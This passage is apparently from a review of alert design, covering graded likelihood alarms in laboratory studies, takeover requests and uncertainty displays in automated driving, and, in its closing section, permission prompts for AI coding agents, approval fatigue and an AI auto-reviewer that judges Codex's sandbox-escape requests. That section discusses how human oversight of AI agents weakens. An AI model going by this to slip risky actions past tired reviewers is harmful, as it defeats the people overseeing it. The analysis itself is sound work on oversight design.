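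In the simulations by Turan and by Zhang and colleagues, every case sent for review adds to the reviewer's load, whether or not it needed review, so they model overload but not learned distrust. A reviewer who has approved 60 harmless requests may also expect the next one to be harmless. Turan proposes a study that fits the fatigue curve to real reviewers. Varying the share of dangerous requests in that study would show how much of the decline in reviewers' performance comes from fatigue rather than from this expectation.

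## Graded likelihood alarms

The best single threshold depends on how many alerts the supervisor has time to check. A likelihood alarm avoids part of this problem by using more than one threshold. It might show a red light when a failure is likely and an amber light when a failure is only possible, so the supervisor can respond to them differently.

### The original design

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz introduced graded likelihood alarms in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). An automated monitor computes how likely a dangerous event is, and the alerting signal shows that likelihood. Sorkin and colleagues built one version that used colours and another that used phrases in synthetic speech. Both had four levels, two for a probable event and two for a probable all-clear.

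Participants in the experiment mainly performed a tracking task. They also watched a display of four numbers and decided, with an automated monitor's help, whether the numbers came from a normal or an abnormal state. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that automated monitors can improve performance on both tasks, that likelihood displays can help people divide their attention and make decisions, and that they do not necessarily add to the load on attention.

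Only four people took part, and the first conclusion is about having any monitor, graded or not. According to Wickens and Colcombe, grading itself made no difference to tracking and improved decisions about the numbers only when tracking was difficult.

Colours can also mislead, because many alarms use them to show urgency. A collision warning that goes from amber to red usually means that less time is left. In a likelihood alarm, amber means a lower estimated probability of failure than red, but the failure can be just as serious.

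### A red level and an amber level

In the earlier example with 1,000 cases and 20 failures, the designer could use both the lenient and the strict threshold. Cases above the strict threshold would turn the light red, and cases between the two would turn it amber.

| Level | Cases per 1,000 | Failures among them | Share that are failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | about 31 | 11 | 36% |
| Amber | about 282 | 8 | 3% |
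| No alert | about 687 | 1 | 0.1% |

Grading the alerts changes neither the machine's sensitivity (d′) nor the number of alerts. With a lenient binary alarm, every alert has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 6%. Grading raises the PPV to 36% for red alerts and lowers it to 3% for the rest.

The next table shows how many failures a supervisor would catch by checking red alerts first and then picking amber ones at random. It compares this with three binary alarms: the lenient one, the strict one, and the intermediate one that gives about 100 alerts.

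| Time available | Lenient binary | Intermediate binary | Strict binary | Red and amber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 checks | 2 | 5 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 checks | 6 | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| 313 checks | 19 | 16 | 11 | 19 |

The graded alarm performs as well as the best binary alarm when the supervisor has very little time or plenty of it. When the supervisor has time for 100 checks, it performs worse than a binary alarm with its threshold set for that workload. Grading therefore helps most when the supervisor's spare time varies or the designer can't predict it.

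These figures depend on the supervisor checking amber alerts. Only 1 in 35 is true, and a supervisor who learns this may stop looking at them. In that case, 8 of the 20 failures go unchecked, and the graded alarm catches no more than the strict binary one. It also interrupts the supervisor 282 more times, unless the amber light is easy to ignore.

### The benefit when most alarms are false

Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, used rarer failures than most laboratory studies. Their 30 students did a tracking task and managed fuel levels on one screen while an alarm on a second screen, at right angles to the first, warned of engine trouble. Pressing a key showed the oil temperature and pressure, so responding to an alarm meant checking it against these readings. There was a 1% chance of a failure each second. The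 alarm went off 100 times in a 30-minute session, and 18 of the alarms were true.

Each student used two versions of the alarm. In the binary version, all 100 alarms looked and sounded the same. In the graded version, 16 were red "danger" alarms, of which 14 were true, and 84 were yellow "warning" alarms, of which 4 were true. The students knew these proportions.

| Share of alarms that students responded to | Binary alarm | Likelihood alarm |
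|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 56% | 80% |
| False alarms | 54% | 27% |
| All alarms | 54% | 37% |

Students could not tell true binary alarms from false ones and answered both about equally often. With the graded alarm, they answered fewer alarms overall but more of the true ones, and the increase in true alarms answered was larger when workload was high.

The 80% figure combines alarm levels with different response rates. Students must have answered about a quarter of the false yellow alarms. If they answered the true yellow alarms at the same rate, they answered about 13 of the 14 true red alarms but only one of the four true yellow ones.

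This was reasonable under the scoring rules, which made checking worthwhile when an alarm's PPV was above about 14%. The binary alarm's PPV of 18% was only just above that level, and the points didn't count any loss on the other tasks. The graded alarm's PPVs of 88% and 5% made the decision easy. Ignoring the yellow alarms would have been a mistake if a missed failure had lost 30 times as many points as a needless check.

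Bustamante (2005) reports in a master's thesis, *Using Signal Detection Theory to Examine the Effects of Workload*, that students corrected engine problems more successfully with the graded alarm. The thesis also had 30 participants and probably describes the same experiment.

The advantage of graded alarms can vanish when most alarms are true. Clark and Bustamante (2008), in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, gave 40 students similar tasks with a malfunction probability of either 10% or 90%. A score of 0.5 on their accuracy measure means that people treat true and false alarms alike. At 10%, accuracy was 0.51 with the binary alarm and 0.77 with the graded one. At 90%, it was 0.50 with both, because the students answered practically every alarm. Answering every alarm is sensible when nine in ten are true, so grading had nothing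 to improve.

Clark, Ingebritsen and Bustamante (2010) compared binary and likelihood alarms in two kinds of automation, one prone to false alarms and one prone to misses. Decisions were best with the likelihood alarm in the false-alarm-prone system. A miss-prone alarm goes off only on strong evidence, so it produces fewer doubtful alerts to sort. In an earlier experiment by Clark, Peyton and Bustamante, a likelihood alarm with a lenient first threshold did no better than a miss-prone binary alarm, suggesting that a strict binary alarm is a serious alternative.

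### Fewer needless responses, but as many missed failures

In 2014, Wiczorek and Manzey compared a graded likelihood alarm with a binary alarm, using 60 participants in the simulated chemical plant described earlier. Both flagged 68 of 100 containers. All 68 binary alerts were red and had a PPV of 43%. The graded version gave 16 alarms with a PPV of 88% and 52 warnings with a PPV of 29%.

Among participants who could not check the containers, those with binary alerts answered 67% of them. Those with graded alerts answered 47% overall (99% of the alarms and 31% of the warnings) and made significantly fewer wrong decisions.

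Participants' average response rates suggest that nearly all the benefit of the graded alarm came from fewer needless repairs. About 30 of the containers were faulty, and the alerts included 29 of these. Answering 67% of the binary alerts would catch about 19 faulty containers and lead to about 26 needless repairs. Answering the graded alerts at the observed rates would also catch about 19, but with only about 14 needless repairs. Wiczorek and Manzey wrote that the graded alarm also reduced misses, but these averages suggest little reduction.

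*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, a follow-up by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk with 44 students, supports the same conclusion. It compared a binary alarm with three-level and four-level versions, counting the green "all clear" as a level. Participants could not check the containers, and they knew the PPV of each kind of alert.

| Alarm | Alert | PPV | Alerts per 100 containers | Alerts answered, on average |
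|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red | 43% | 68 | 38 |
| Three-level | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 52 | 12 |
| Four-level | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 18 | 12 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 34 | 1 |

Participants made the fewest wrong decisions with the four-level alarm and the most with the binary alarm, and all the differences between alarms were significant. The gain came from fewer needless repairs, and the number of missed faults did not differ significantly. By the same kind of estimate as above, participants caught about 16 faulty containers with the binary alarm, 17 or 18 with three levels and 20 with four. With about 15 people in each group, a real difference of this size could easily fail to reach significance.

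In these two experiments, the effect of grading on missed failures depended on how readily people answered the binary alarm. In the first, they answered two-thirds of its alerts, and grading did not reduce misses. In the second, they answered just over half, and grading may have reduced misses slightly.

### How many levels

In the table, participants mostly responded to red and amber and treated yellow like green. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that people had simplified the four-level alarm into a binary one with a stricter threshold. If so, a designer could provide that binary alarm instead.

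Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020), in *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, tested this directly. They compared the same three alarms with a binary alarm that used the middle threshold of the four-level version, which gave it a PPV of 69%. They randomly assigned 60 students to the four alarms and analysed the results of 59.

Every participant with the strict binary alarm responded to nearly all of its alerts and left nearly all the other containers alone. These participants had the best overall sensitivity and missed significantly fewer faults than any other group. By design, the strict alarm failed to flag about seven of the 30 faulty containers, compared with one for the lenient alarm. Participants with the lenient alarm still missed more faults because they ignored so many alerts.

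The four-level alarm came second. It was significantly better than the lenient binary alarm on sensitivity, while the three-level alarm was not. Ten of the 14 people using the four-level alarm ignored nearly all yellow alerts, and at least half responded to nearly all amber ones, much as Wiczorek and colleagues had suspected.

The two papers may share data. Their alarm settings are identical, and the three groups they have in common probably total 44 people in both. The later paper is therefore strong evidence for the strict alarm but might not independently confirm the other results.

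The scoring also favoured a single strict threshold. Misses and needless repairs carried the same penalty, so an alert was worth answering if its PPV was above 50%. The yellow alerts, at 18%, were not worth answering, and answering the amber ones, at exactly 50%, made no difference to the expected score. The strict threshold was therefore the best place to divide the alerts. If the penalty for a miss had been ten times that for a needless repair, even the yellow alerts would have been worth answering, and the strict alarm would have hidden them.

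Other studies give little reason to add many levels. Zirk and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment by Shurtleff in which people identified shapes as friend or foe using a binary alarm or one with four, six or eight levels. Four and eight levels were significantly better than two, but the three graded versions did not differ significantly from one another. In a 2002 study, St. John and Manes found that a six-level alarm was better than a binary one in a visual search, but they did not compare it with a three-level alarm.

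The argument for more levels, as Balaud and Manzey (2015) give it, is that each extra level gives the operator a more precise estimate of how likely a critical event is. According to Zirk and colleagues, an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, which used slightly different thresholds, did find four levels significantly better than three.

A level is useful only if it would change what the supervisor does. Suppose ignoring a failure costs 100 minutes, a needless response costs 10 minutes, and a check that always gives the right answer costs two. The cheapest course depends on the probability of failure:

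- Below 2%, ignore the case.
- Between 2% and 80%, check it.
- Above 80%, respond without checking.

Three possible actions call for three alarm levels. If checking is impossible, only two actions are left, and one threshold at about 9% is enough. Checking was impossible in the 2020 experiment, where participants could only repair a container or let it pass.

The red and amber alerts in the example, at 36% and 3%, both fall in the range where checking is best, so a supervisor with unlimited time should check both, and grading would make no difference. Grading helps a supervisor who can't check everything decide where to start. A list sorted by probability would be better for this than any fixed number of colours, at least when the cases can wait long enough to form a list.

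### Where to put the cuts

The lower cut determines which cases the supervisor sees at all, and the cost rule for binary alarms applies to it with little change. The upper cut determines which alerts the supervisor can treat as nearly certain. In the chemical plant, people answered nearly all alerts with a PPV of 88% and about two-thirds of those with a PPV of 50%. The rate fell to between 23% and 31% at a PPV of 29% and to almost zero at 18%.

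When failures are rare, a red level with a PPV of about 88%, as in most of these experiments, can be nearly empty. With 20 failures in 1,000 cases and a d′ of 2.2, it would contain only about two of the failures. At a PPV of 50% it would contain about eight, and at 36% it would contain 11. The designer has to choose between a red level that people always believe and one that covers most of the failures.

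The chemical plant experiments avoided this problem because 30% of the containers were faulty. Bustamante and Bliss avoided it at a base rate of 1% because their simulated alarm had a d′ of nearly 4, which put 14 of 18 failures into the red level. Grading works well when the monitor is good, but with a poor monitor and rare failures, most failures end up among the doubtful cases wherever the designer sets the thresholds.

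The participants also knew what each level meant, because the experimenters told them its PPV or let them learn it from feedback. A supervisor who sees only the words "warning" and "danger" has to guess how likely a failure is. If the designer defines the levels by a raw score rather than an up-to-date probability of failure, each level's PPV falls when failures become rarer, but its name and colour stay the same.

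### Better decisions or more time

A likelihood alarm could help people make better decisions about alerts, or it could let them spend less time on alerts and do their other work better. The evidence for better decisions is much more consistent.

The strongest sign that graded alarms free attention comes from a 2014 experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey. Participants with the graded alarm completed significantly more chemical orders than those with the binary one, whether or not they could check the containers. When checks were possible, participants with the binary alarm checked 92% of all alerts. Those with the graded alarm checked 92% of the warnings but only 37% of the alarms, and responded to the other 63% of alarms without checking. That makes about 63 checks with the binary alarm and 54 with the graded one.

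Making nine fewer checks saves 18 minutes if each check takes two minutes, but little time if each takes a few seconds. Both groups made equally few wrong decisions when they could check, so the only benefit of grading in that condition was the time it saved.

Neither later experiment in the same simulated plant found a difference in the number of orders. Wiczorek and colleagues think this is because participants answered a similar number of alerts with all three alarms. Participants had answered about 70% of the binary alerts in 2014 but only about 55% in the later experiment, so grading could save them less work.

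A graded alarm therefore frees attention mainly for people who still respond to alerts conscientiously. Someone who ignores half of a binary alarm's alerts already saves that time, but misses true alerts. A credible red level may even add to this person's work, because some alerts are now worth answering.

### The objection that people will ignore the lower levels

Bustamante and Bliss discuss the concern that likelihood displays could endanger flights by making pilots respond less. Their results partly confirm this, since the overall response rate fell from 54% to 37%.

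They reply that the overall response rate is the wrong measure. Most of the lost responses were to false alarms, and responses to true alarms increased. The overall rate was misleading for the air traffic controllers too.

Wiczorek and colleagues accept that a graded alarm may increase the total number of ignored alerts. But they argue that it moves the ignored alerts into the warning level, where ignoring an alert is more often correct.

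Graded alarms should also damage trust less than binary ones when a warning proves unneeded. A binary alarm that proves false looks like a mistake, but a light that means "possibly faulty" is not exactly wrong if the container turns out to be fine. In the 2014 experiment, participants did rate the graded alarm as more trustworthy than the binary one, although the two flagged the same number of containers. However, when participants could check the containers, trust in the graded alarm fell during the session while trust in the binary alarm rose slightly. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people with the graded alarm mostly checked its weakest alerts, so they saw it at its least accurate.

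This could matter more over months of work. In the red and amber example, the supervisor gets about nine amber alerts for every red one, and 97% of the amber alerts are unneeded. None of these experiments lasted longer than a few hours, so it is unknown whether seeing so many unneeded amber alerts would eventually make the red ones less credible.

These replies answer the objection about learned distrust better than the objection that true failures go unanswered. Moving the cry-wolf effect into the amber level means that supervisors will miss most of the eight real failures there. Ignoring an amber alert is correct 97% of the time, but that does little to justify the misses if one of them could kill someone.

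One remedy would be to grade alerts by expected loss, which is the probability of a failure multiplied by the harm it would do. A 3% chance of a fire would then be red and a 30% chance of a misprint amber. But many red alerts would again be false alarms, and red would lose the credibility that made it useful. The designer could instead use colour only for likelihood and require a response to certain kinds of alert whatever their colour, as the pilots' instructions for collision warnings do.

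Grading also does little to reduce overload if every level interrupts, because an amber alert that chimes takes almost as much attention as a red one. Designers could make the lower level silent or collect its alerts for review at a quiet moment. This would work better for a classifier's uncertain answers than for a car losing track of lane markings. Neither level helps a supervisor who doesn't recognise the danger, since a probability of failure doesn't identify what is about to fail.

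### When a binary alarm works as well or better

The main contrary evidence from before 2020 comes from Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit experiments, which also tested a three-level version of their traffic alert. A middle level, shown in amber or spoken as "traffic, traffic", marked aircraft that would pass close to the three-mile limit. It gave no general benefit in either experiment. In the first, average tracking error was 282, compared with 265 for the binary alert, and the increase occurred mainly with visual alerts. In the second, the visual version slowed responses when tracking was difficult.

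Wiczorek and Manzey question whether this was really a likelihood alarm, because the levels stood for distances between aircraft. But the levels did differ in likelihood. In the first experiment, 30 of 37 top-level alerts and 10 of 21 middle-level alerts were true. A more convincing explanation is that pilots had reason to look at the display for every alert, so the extra level only gave them something more to interpret. About half of the aircraft were on a conflict course, the binary alert's PPV was already 78%, and even a middle-level alert was true about half the time.

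That explanation fits Clark and Bustamante's findings at a malfunction rate of 90%. It fits the four experiments in Colcombe's dissertation less well. They included three-level alerts at lower thresholds, where grading should help most, but the graded alerts did not make up for the harm that the extra false alarms did to other tasks.

A recent experiment found that grading can do harm. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had graduate students search images of baggage for weapons and other forbidden items with an automated aid. The binary version displayed "danger" or "safe". The graded version added "warning" and "possible safe" for when the aid was less confident, which made it more like a low-confidence alert than the chemical plant alarms are. The aid was right in 70%, 80% or 90% of cases, depending on the group, and 30% of the bags contained a forbidden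 item.

With the binary aid, participants' sensitivity rose with the aid's reliability and was always higher than the aid's own. With the graded aid, participants' sensitivity fell to a d′ of 1.87 at 90% reliability. The aid alone had a d′ of 2.56, so participants would have done better to accept its judgements without looking. At 70% and 80% reliability, participants' sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two versions.

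At 90% reliability, the aid marked only about 16 of 100 bags as doubtful, and about five of those contained a forbidden item. If participants had overruled the aid only on those bags, they could hardly have done so much worse than the aid did alone. The extra labels may have made them doubt its confident judgements too, but Zhou did not report responses to each label separately. Each reliability group had six people, so a similar experiment with more people might well give a different result. In interviews, participants in the 70% group said they wanted more information from a system they did not trust, and Zhou recommends matching the amount of detail to the system's reliability.

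The way a display presents likelihood may matter as much as the number of levels. *Selective access to decision support as a function of event uncertainty* reports an online experiment in which 171 participants used a decision aid of high or low reliability. The aid gave a separate binary cue, a separate likelihood cue, or a likelihood cue integrated with the information itself. Participants were more likely to look for additional information when events were uncertain, and the type of display affected their performance and trust.

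The 2025 journal article of the same title concludes that likelihood cues work best when people perceive them as part of the raw data, and that a binary cue is more effective if the cue has to be separate. On a plant display, an integrated cue might be a gauge needle that changes colour as the reading becomes less certain, while a separate cue would be a coloured lamp beside the gauge. A lamp with several levels gives the supervisor one more thing to read and combine with the gauge.

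Integration made Meyer's participants more likely to keep following worthless warnings. An integrated likelihood cue could therefore make bad estimates harder to ignore, even though it could also help people use good ones.

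## Takeover requests and uncertainty displays in automated driving

In most experiments on graded alarms, participants had to judge the alarm as part of their task, whereas a driver who gets a takeover request may be reading a book. Takeover requests are the low-confidence alerts that researchers have studied most, and this research shows the drawbacks of needless alerts when the person has stopped watching the machine altogether.

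Takeover requests are central to Level 3 automation, in which the driver may do other things but must take over within seconds when the car requires it. Germany's motor transport authority approved Europe's first Level 3 system in December 2021, for speeds of up to 60 km/h on freeways and similar roads. According to *Automated driving* (2022), a release from the German vehicle-inspection company DEKRA, the law lets drivers of these cars look away from the traffic but requires them to stay alert enough to take over at any time.

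### Why designers should expect needless requests

In *The Effect of Urgency of Take-Over Requests During Highly Automated Driving*, Naujoks, Mai and Neukum expected that cars would sometimes request a takeover in situations they were handling safely, and warned that this could make later requests less effective and discourage people from using the system.

In their simulator experiment, the car gave the same takeover request in very different situations. Sixteen people read magazine articles while the car drove itself through dense traffic at 50 km/h. The request came where the lane markings ended on a straight road, where temporary markings began at roadworks, and on a bend where drivers could see no obvious reason for it. On the straight road, nobody had to correct anything immediately. On the bend, two drivers took over so late that the car ended up in the next lane.

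A designer who wants a takeover request on the bend will probably have to accept one on the straight road too, since the car loses the lane markings in both places. Drivers looking at a magazine cannot tell which they are on. In half of the cases, they had their hands on the wheel within about two seconds of the request. In five of the 48 cases, they had stopped reading and taken the wheel before the request came, so it gave them no new information.

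Answering a needless takeover request takes a driver much more time and attention than silencing a beep. DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) describes test drives in which people took an average of 5.1 seconds to put their hands on the wheel after a clearly communicated request. The request also led them to spend more time afterward looking at the traffic and the car's controls, about 44% of a ten-minute period instead of 35%, which left them nearly a minute less for whatever they had been doing.

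Takeover requests are also hard to check without much effort. Students in the chemical plant experiments could look at a heat image for eight seconds and go back to their orders. A driver who wants to know whether a request is justified has to put down the book, look up and make sense of the traffic, which is most of the work of taking over.

### Requests that never came

DEKRA and the Technical University of Dresden tested needless and missing takeover requests in a real car. Thirty-six people rode round a test track at up to 50 km/h in a prototype that steered and braked by itself. A safety driver sat beside them, and an experimenter in the back triggered each event. After several uneventful laps, each person got one needless takeover request and three failures without any request. In the failures, the car drove over the stop line at a stop sign, drifted slowly into the opposite lane, or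 swerved to avoid an obstacle that wasn't there.

Some participants only had to watch the drive and step in when necessary. The others had a visually demanding task on a tablet. The researchers counted a takeover as successful if the driver made the right manoeuvre before reaching the point of a possible collision.

Everyone took over successfully after the needless request. When the automation failed without warning, between 58% and 89% of the tablet group did not take over successfully, depending on the event. Among those who only had to watch, the figure was between 24% and 61%. More than 60% of this second group let the car cross the stop line, and more than 30% did not stop it drifting out of its lane.

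DEKRA says the tablet group failed about twice as often in every event, but that is impossible for the stop line, because doubling a 60% failure rate gives 120%. TU Dresden's *Automated driving* (2022) says successful takeovers fell by about half, which fits the figures better. With only 36 people in two groups, one person's result would change a group's rate by several percentage points.

The experiment provides little evidence about the cry-wolf effect because no driver got a true request after the false one. It does show how much drivers depend on the request when the car fails, since most drivers with a tablet and many with no other task did not respond successfully.

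Suppose a car fails 100 times and requests a takeover for 95 of the failures with a low alert threshold, or 70 with a high one. If drivers answer every request in time and handle failures that come without a request as badly as the tablet group did, they would mishandle three or four failures with the low threshold and 17 to 27 with the high one. The low threshold would lose this advantage only if its extra false alarms made drivers miss roughly 15% to 23% of the true requests.

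An experiment could test whether the cry-wolf effect is that large by giving drivers many needless requests and then a real one, but few researchers have done anything like this. DEKRA estimates that less than a tenth of published takeover research deals with system failures caused by a fault, and there appears to be even less research on repeated needless requests.

### After one needless request

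The test drives in the 2024 release come closer, because they followed drivers for some time after a request. Forty-nine people with no experience of highly automated cars took a 40-minute drive on the same track. They believed the car was driving itself, but a safety driver in the passenger seat was steering it with a joystick behind a low partition. The participants worked on emails, read or did whatever else they liked.

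After several uneventful laps, some drivers got a takeover request for no apparent reason, while the others got one with the message "sensor malfunction". A few minutes later, the car drifted into the oncoming lane without any warning.

DEKRA found no major difference in where the two groups looked after an explained or unexplained takeover request, and no significant difference in their loss of trust. The unexplained request should have done more harm if needless requests discredit the car's warnings. Trust in the system fell somewhat overall, and both groups watched the road more.

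More watching is not what the cry-wolf effect predicts. A driver who had learned to dismiss requests would have gone on reading. These drivers seem to have doubted the car, or at least to have remembered that it could hand control back at any moment. Even the explained request had this effect, so the reminder may have mattered more than the error. (Every participant got one of the two requests, so the experiment had no group to show whether people would have watched the road more as the drive went on anyway.)

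The extra watching did not help when the car drifted. None of the drivers took over safely and in time. Six took over a little late and just kept the car from leaving its lane completely, and 40 reacted too late or not at all. Their heart rates changed little, and DEKRA's explanation is that most of them never recognised the slow drift as dangerous. Other activities also took up much of their attention. Distrust of alerts can hardly account for the failures, because there was no alert.

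Trust can also recover after a takeover request. When drivers in a simulator rated their trust repeatedly during one drive, it fell by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale after the first request, then returned to its earlier level with more trouble-free driving. It fell by about 0.6 points after a malfunction in which the car gave a signal and pulled over by itself, and also recovered. After a second request near the end of the drive, trust had not recovered by the last rating, though that rating came soon afterwards. Drivers who had learned beforehand what causes a malfunction, and had experienced one during practice, showed no significant drop.

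These ratings concern only one or two requests, each made for a reason. A driver who gets three or four false requests an hour, as in the earlier calculation, may not have time to recover between them.

### When the car's information is often wrong

*Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) measured responses to several takeover requests in a row. Thirty people each took two simulated drives of about seven minutes with a small talking robot in the car. The robot asked them to take over for roadworks, fog and similar events, and told them what was happening and why. Its statements were all accurate for 15 people, while one in three was wrong for the other 15.

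People with the inaccurate robot took control 2.45 seconds after the request ended, while those with the accurate one took control after 1.54 seconds. At 130 km/h, the highest speed limit in the simulation, a car travels about 33 metres in the extra 0.91 seconds.

Inaccurate information had less effect on whether people took over at all. Participants declined only nine of 240 requests, although the researchers had told them they did not have to comply. The inaccurate robot got significantly fewer takeovers only in the version that gave a short message and left the driver to ask for more. The researchers attribute this to the message style, but everyone had this version in the second drive, after a first drive with a robot that explained everything at once. By then, the group with the inaccurate robot had heard wrong statements for a whole drive, so distrust may have had more time to build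 up.

The takeover requests were correct, because the roadworks and fog were present. The experiment therefore shows that errors in the other information a machine gives people can slow their response to its requests. This is close to the cry-wolf effect but may be weaker than the effect of repeated needless takeovers.

### False alarms from other car warnings

Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, tested how the order of true and false alerts affects drivers. Their 80 participants drove on a simulated three-lane highway for about half an hour and received three alerts that an emergency vehicle was coming up behind and that they should make way. An ambulance or police car passed about 18 seconds after each of the two true alerts, and no emergency vehicle came after the false one.

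One group got the false alert first and the other got it second. The researchers measured how many seconds each participant delayed the emergency vehicle by being in its way.

| Order of the alerts | Delay at the first true alert | Delay at the second true alert |
|---|---|---|
| True, false, true | 1.6 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| False, true, true | 8.5 seconds | 4.0 seconds |

A single false alert at the start made drivers much slower to move over at the next alert. They improved after one true alert, and by the end the two groups no longer differed significantly. Weibull and colleagues conclude that drivers cope well with a false alarm if they have already had a true one, and that the proportion of false alarms probably matters more than their order.

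When failures are rare, though, almost nobody's first alert is true. At a positive predictive value (PPV) of 4.5%, as in the worked example with one failure in 1,000 cases, a new user has about an even chance that the first 15 alerts will all be false. Most new users would have the slow group's experience, and the true alert that restored that group's response might not come for months.

The recovery may also be weaker for takeover requests. Drivers could check an ambulance alert by seeing whether an ambulance overtook them, but after taking over they can seldom tell whether the request was right.

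Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, gave participants far more false alarms. Participants watched real dashcam clips of one to five seconds and pressed a key when they noticed a hazard that called for immediate action. In some clips, beeps warned of the hazard.

One experiment showed 46 drivers clips that each contained a hazard. In the half of the experiment with warning beeps, one clip in five had no beeps, so the warning sometimes missed a hazard but never gave a false alarm. Participants located the hazard faster with beeps, even when the beeps came a tenth of a second after the hazard began. Beeps half a second before the hazard sped participants up most but reduced their accuracy by about three percentage points.

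The other experiment, with 48 new drivers, added false alarms. Only half of the clips contained a hazard, and beeps sounded in half of the clips. The signal was correct (beeps with a hazard, silence without one) in 80% of the clips for one group and 50% for the other. The beeps did not significantly change how fast or how accurately either group detected hazards, and a further statistical test favoured the conclusion that they had no effect.

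Ignoring the beeps made sense in the group with 50% reliability, because they were as common in safe clips as in dangerous ones and so carried no information. It is harder to explain in the group with 80% reliability, where the beeps had a PPV of 80%. In the chemical plant experiments, participants responded to nearly all alarms with a similar PPV when they had no other information.

The people watching clips could see the road as well as hear the beeps. They judged about 93% of the clips correctly, and the beeps came just as the hazard began, so a warning could add little. Song and Wolfe suggest that beeps might be more useful for distracted drivers or less obvious hazards. Drivers reading a book are distracted in this way, and they cannot rely on their own view of the road instead of a takeover request.

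Two other features of the experiments weaken the case against false alarms. Adding the false alarms meant adding clips without hazards, which changed what participants could expect from each clip. Participants also had to say first whether there was a hazard, rather than just which side it was on. Any of these differences could have removed the benefit.

Song and Wolfe attribute the difference between their result and earlier ones to the number of false alarms. Several earlier simulator studies, which found that drivers still complied with imperfect warnings, had eight or fewer false alarms in a session. In Song and Wolfe's study, the more reliable version had 20 and the less reliable one had 50. If the count matters as well as the proportion, an experiment with a single needless takeover request will underestimate the effect of months of such requests.

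### A display of reliability instead of a request

A car could also continuously display how reliable its automation is and let the driver decide when to take over. *Human Automation Coordination* (Hopkins, 2019), a master's thesis at the University of Toronto, used a driving simulator to compare such a display, which showed reliability in steps, with a takeover request issued six seconds before a failure. Some failures were predictable from cues outside the car, and others had no such cues.

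Both the takeover request and the reliability display improved takeovers compared with no display. When failures were predictable, drivers appeared to take over sooner and better with the reliability display than with the request. Hopkins found that, in general, people put their hands on the wheel earlier and understood the situation better when failures were predictable. A display that shows reliability gradually declining probably works best when the driver can look up and see why.

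An uncertainty display seems at first to avoid the cry-wolf problem, because a reading that falls from high to medium and rises again is not a false alarm. Drivers may also learn more from it. A driver who looks up, leaves the car in control and sees it cope finds out what a medium reading means. They would miss this by taking the wheel.

Drivers can still lose trust in drops in the display's reading. Suppose the reading falls to a low level 100 times and the car fails after five of those drops. A driver who looks up each time will see nothing happen 95 times, the same as with 100 takeover requests that have a PPV of 5%. Drivers may tolerate more of these false alarms because each one requires only a glance instead of a takeover, but nobody seems to have tested this over weeks of driving.

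The display also works only if the driver looks at it. If a driver glances at it every 20 seconds and the reading falls six seconds before a failure, the chance of a glance in those six seconds is 30%. A driver who needs 5.1 seconds to take the wheel, as in the DEKRA tests, has to glance within 0.9 seconds after the drop, and the chance of that is less than 5%. If the reading falls 30 seconds before the failure, a driver who glances every 20 seconds will see it with at least ten seconds left.

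A continuous display therefore suits conditions that get worse slowly, such as snowfall or fading light, but it does little to protect drivers from a sensor that fails without warning. Drivers could look at the display more often, but then they would be back to monitoring the car, which Level 3 automation is supposed to free them from.

Showing more information has its own drawbacks. Taylor and colleagues cite work in which information about a system's uncertainty lowered trust, and in which extra information reduced performance under time pressure because people needed time to absorb it. They also cite experiments in which more transparent systems lost less trust when they proved unreliable. Lower trust may be good in a car whose drivers mostly miss its silent failures, unless it leads them to switch off a system that drives more safely than they do.

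One compromise is a staged alarm, in which the car first prompts the driver to watch the road when it becomes uncertain and requests a takeover only if the uncertainty persists or grows. If a needless prompt wastes ten seconds and a needless takeover wastes a minute, the cost rule would allow the prompt at about a sixth of the probability of failure required for a takeover request. The driver would also already be looking at the road when the takeover request came, and could use the remaining seconds to steer.

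However, watching is not enough. In the 2022 track test, a quarter to well over half of the people whose only task was to watch failed to deal with a silent failure. A request to look at the road would probably work better if it also named the problem, such as missing lane markings ahead, so that the driver knew what to look for.

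## Permission prompts from AI coding agents

A developer can answer a permission prompt with one keystroke and without reading it, whereas a driver who is reading a book has to look up to answer a takeover request. Permission prompts also come far more often than takeover requests, sometimes hundreds of times in a session. Most of the data on how people answer permission prompts come from the companies that sell the agents.

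### What triggers a prompt

Permission prompts usually follow fixed rules about types of action. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in Manual mode stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and needs approval to go beyond it. OpenAI's listed triggers include editing a file outside the permitted folders and visiting a new website.

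Neither rule depends on how uncertain the agent is, so an agent that has misunderstood the task can do the wrong thing inside the permitted folders without asking. A true low-confidence alert would warn the user about the misunderstanding.

Many developers would apparently welcome such an alert. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 users of coding agents, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. More than half wanted the agent to pause when their instructions were ambiguous.

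### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August the rate had reached 97%. The company links such rates to approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. The term does not distinguish between overload, habit, and a learned belief that prompts are nearly always harmless.

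A 97% approval rate does not by itself show inattention, since most commands are safe. If 1 prompt in 100 deserves refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 99%, one percentage point less than someone who approves everything without reading. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second AI agent at OpenAI that judges Codex's requests to leave the sandbox. The agent approved 99.1% of them. By that standard, people who refuse 3% of prompts may be refusing too many, although Claude Code and Codex ask about different actions.

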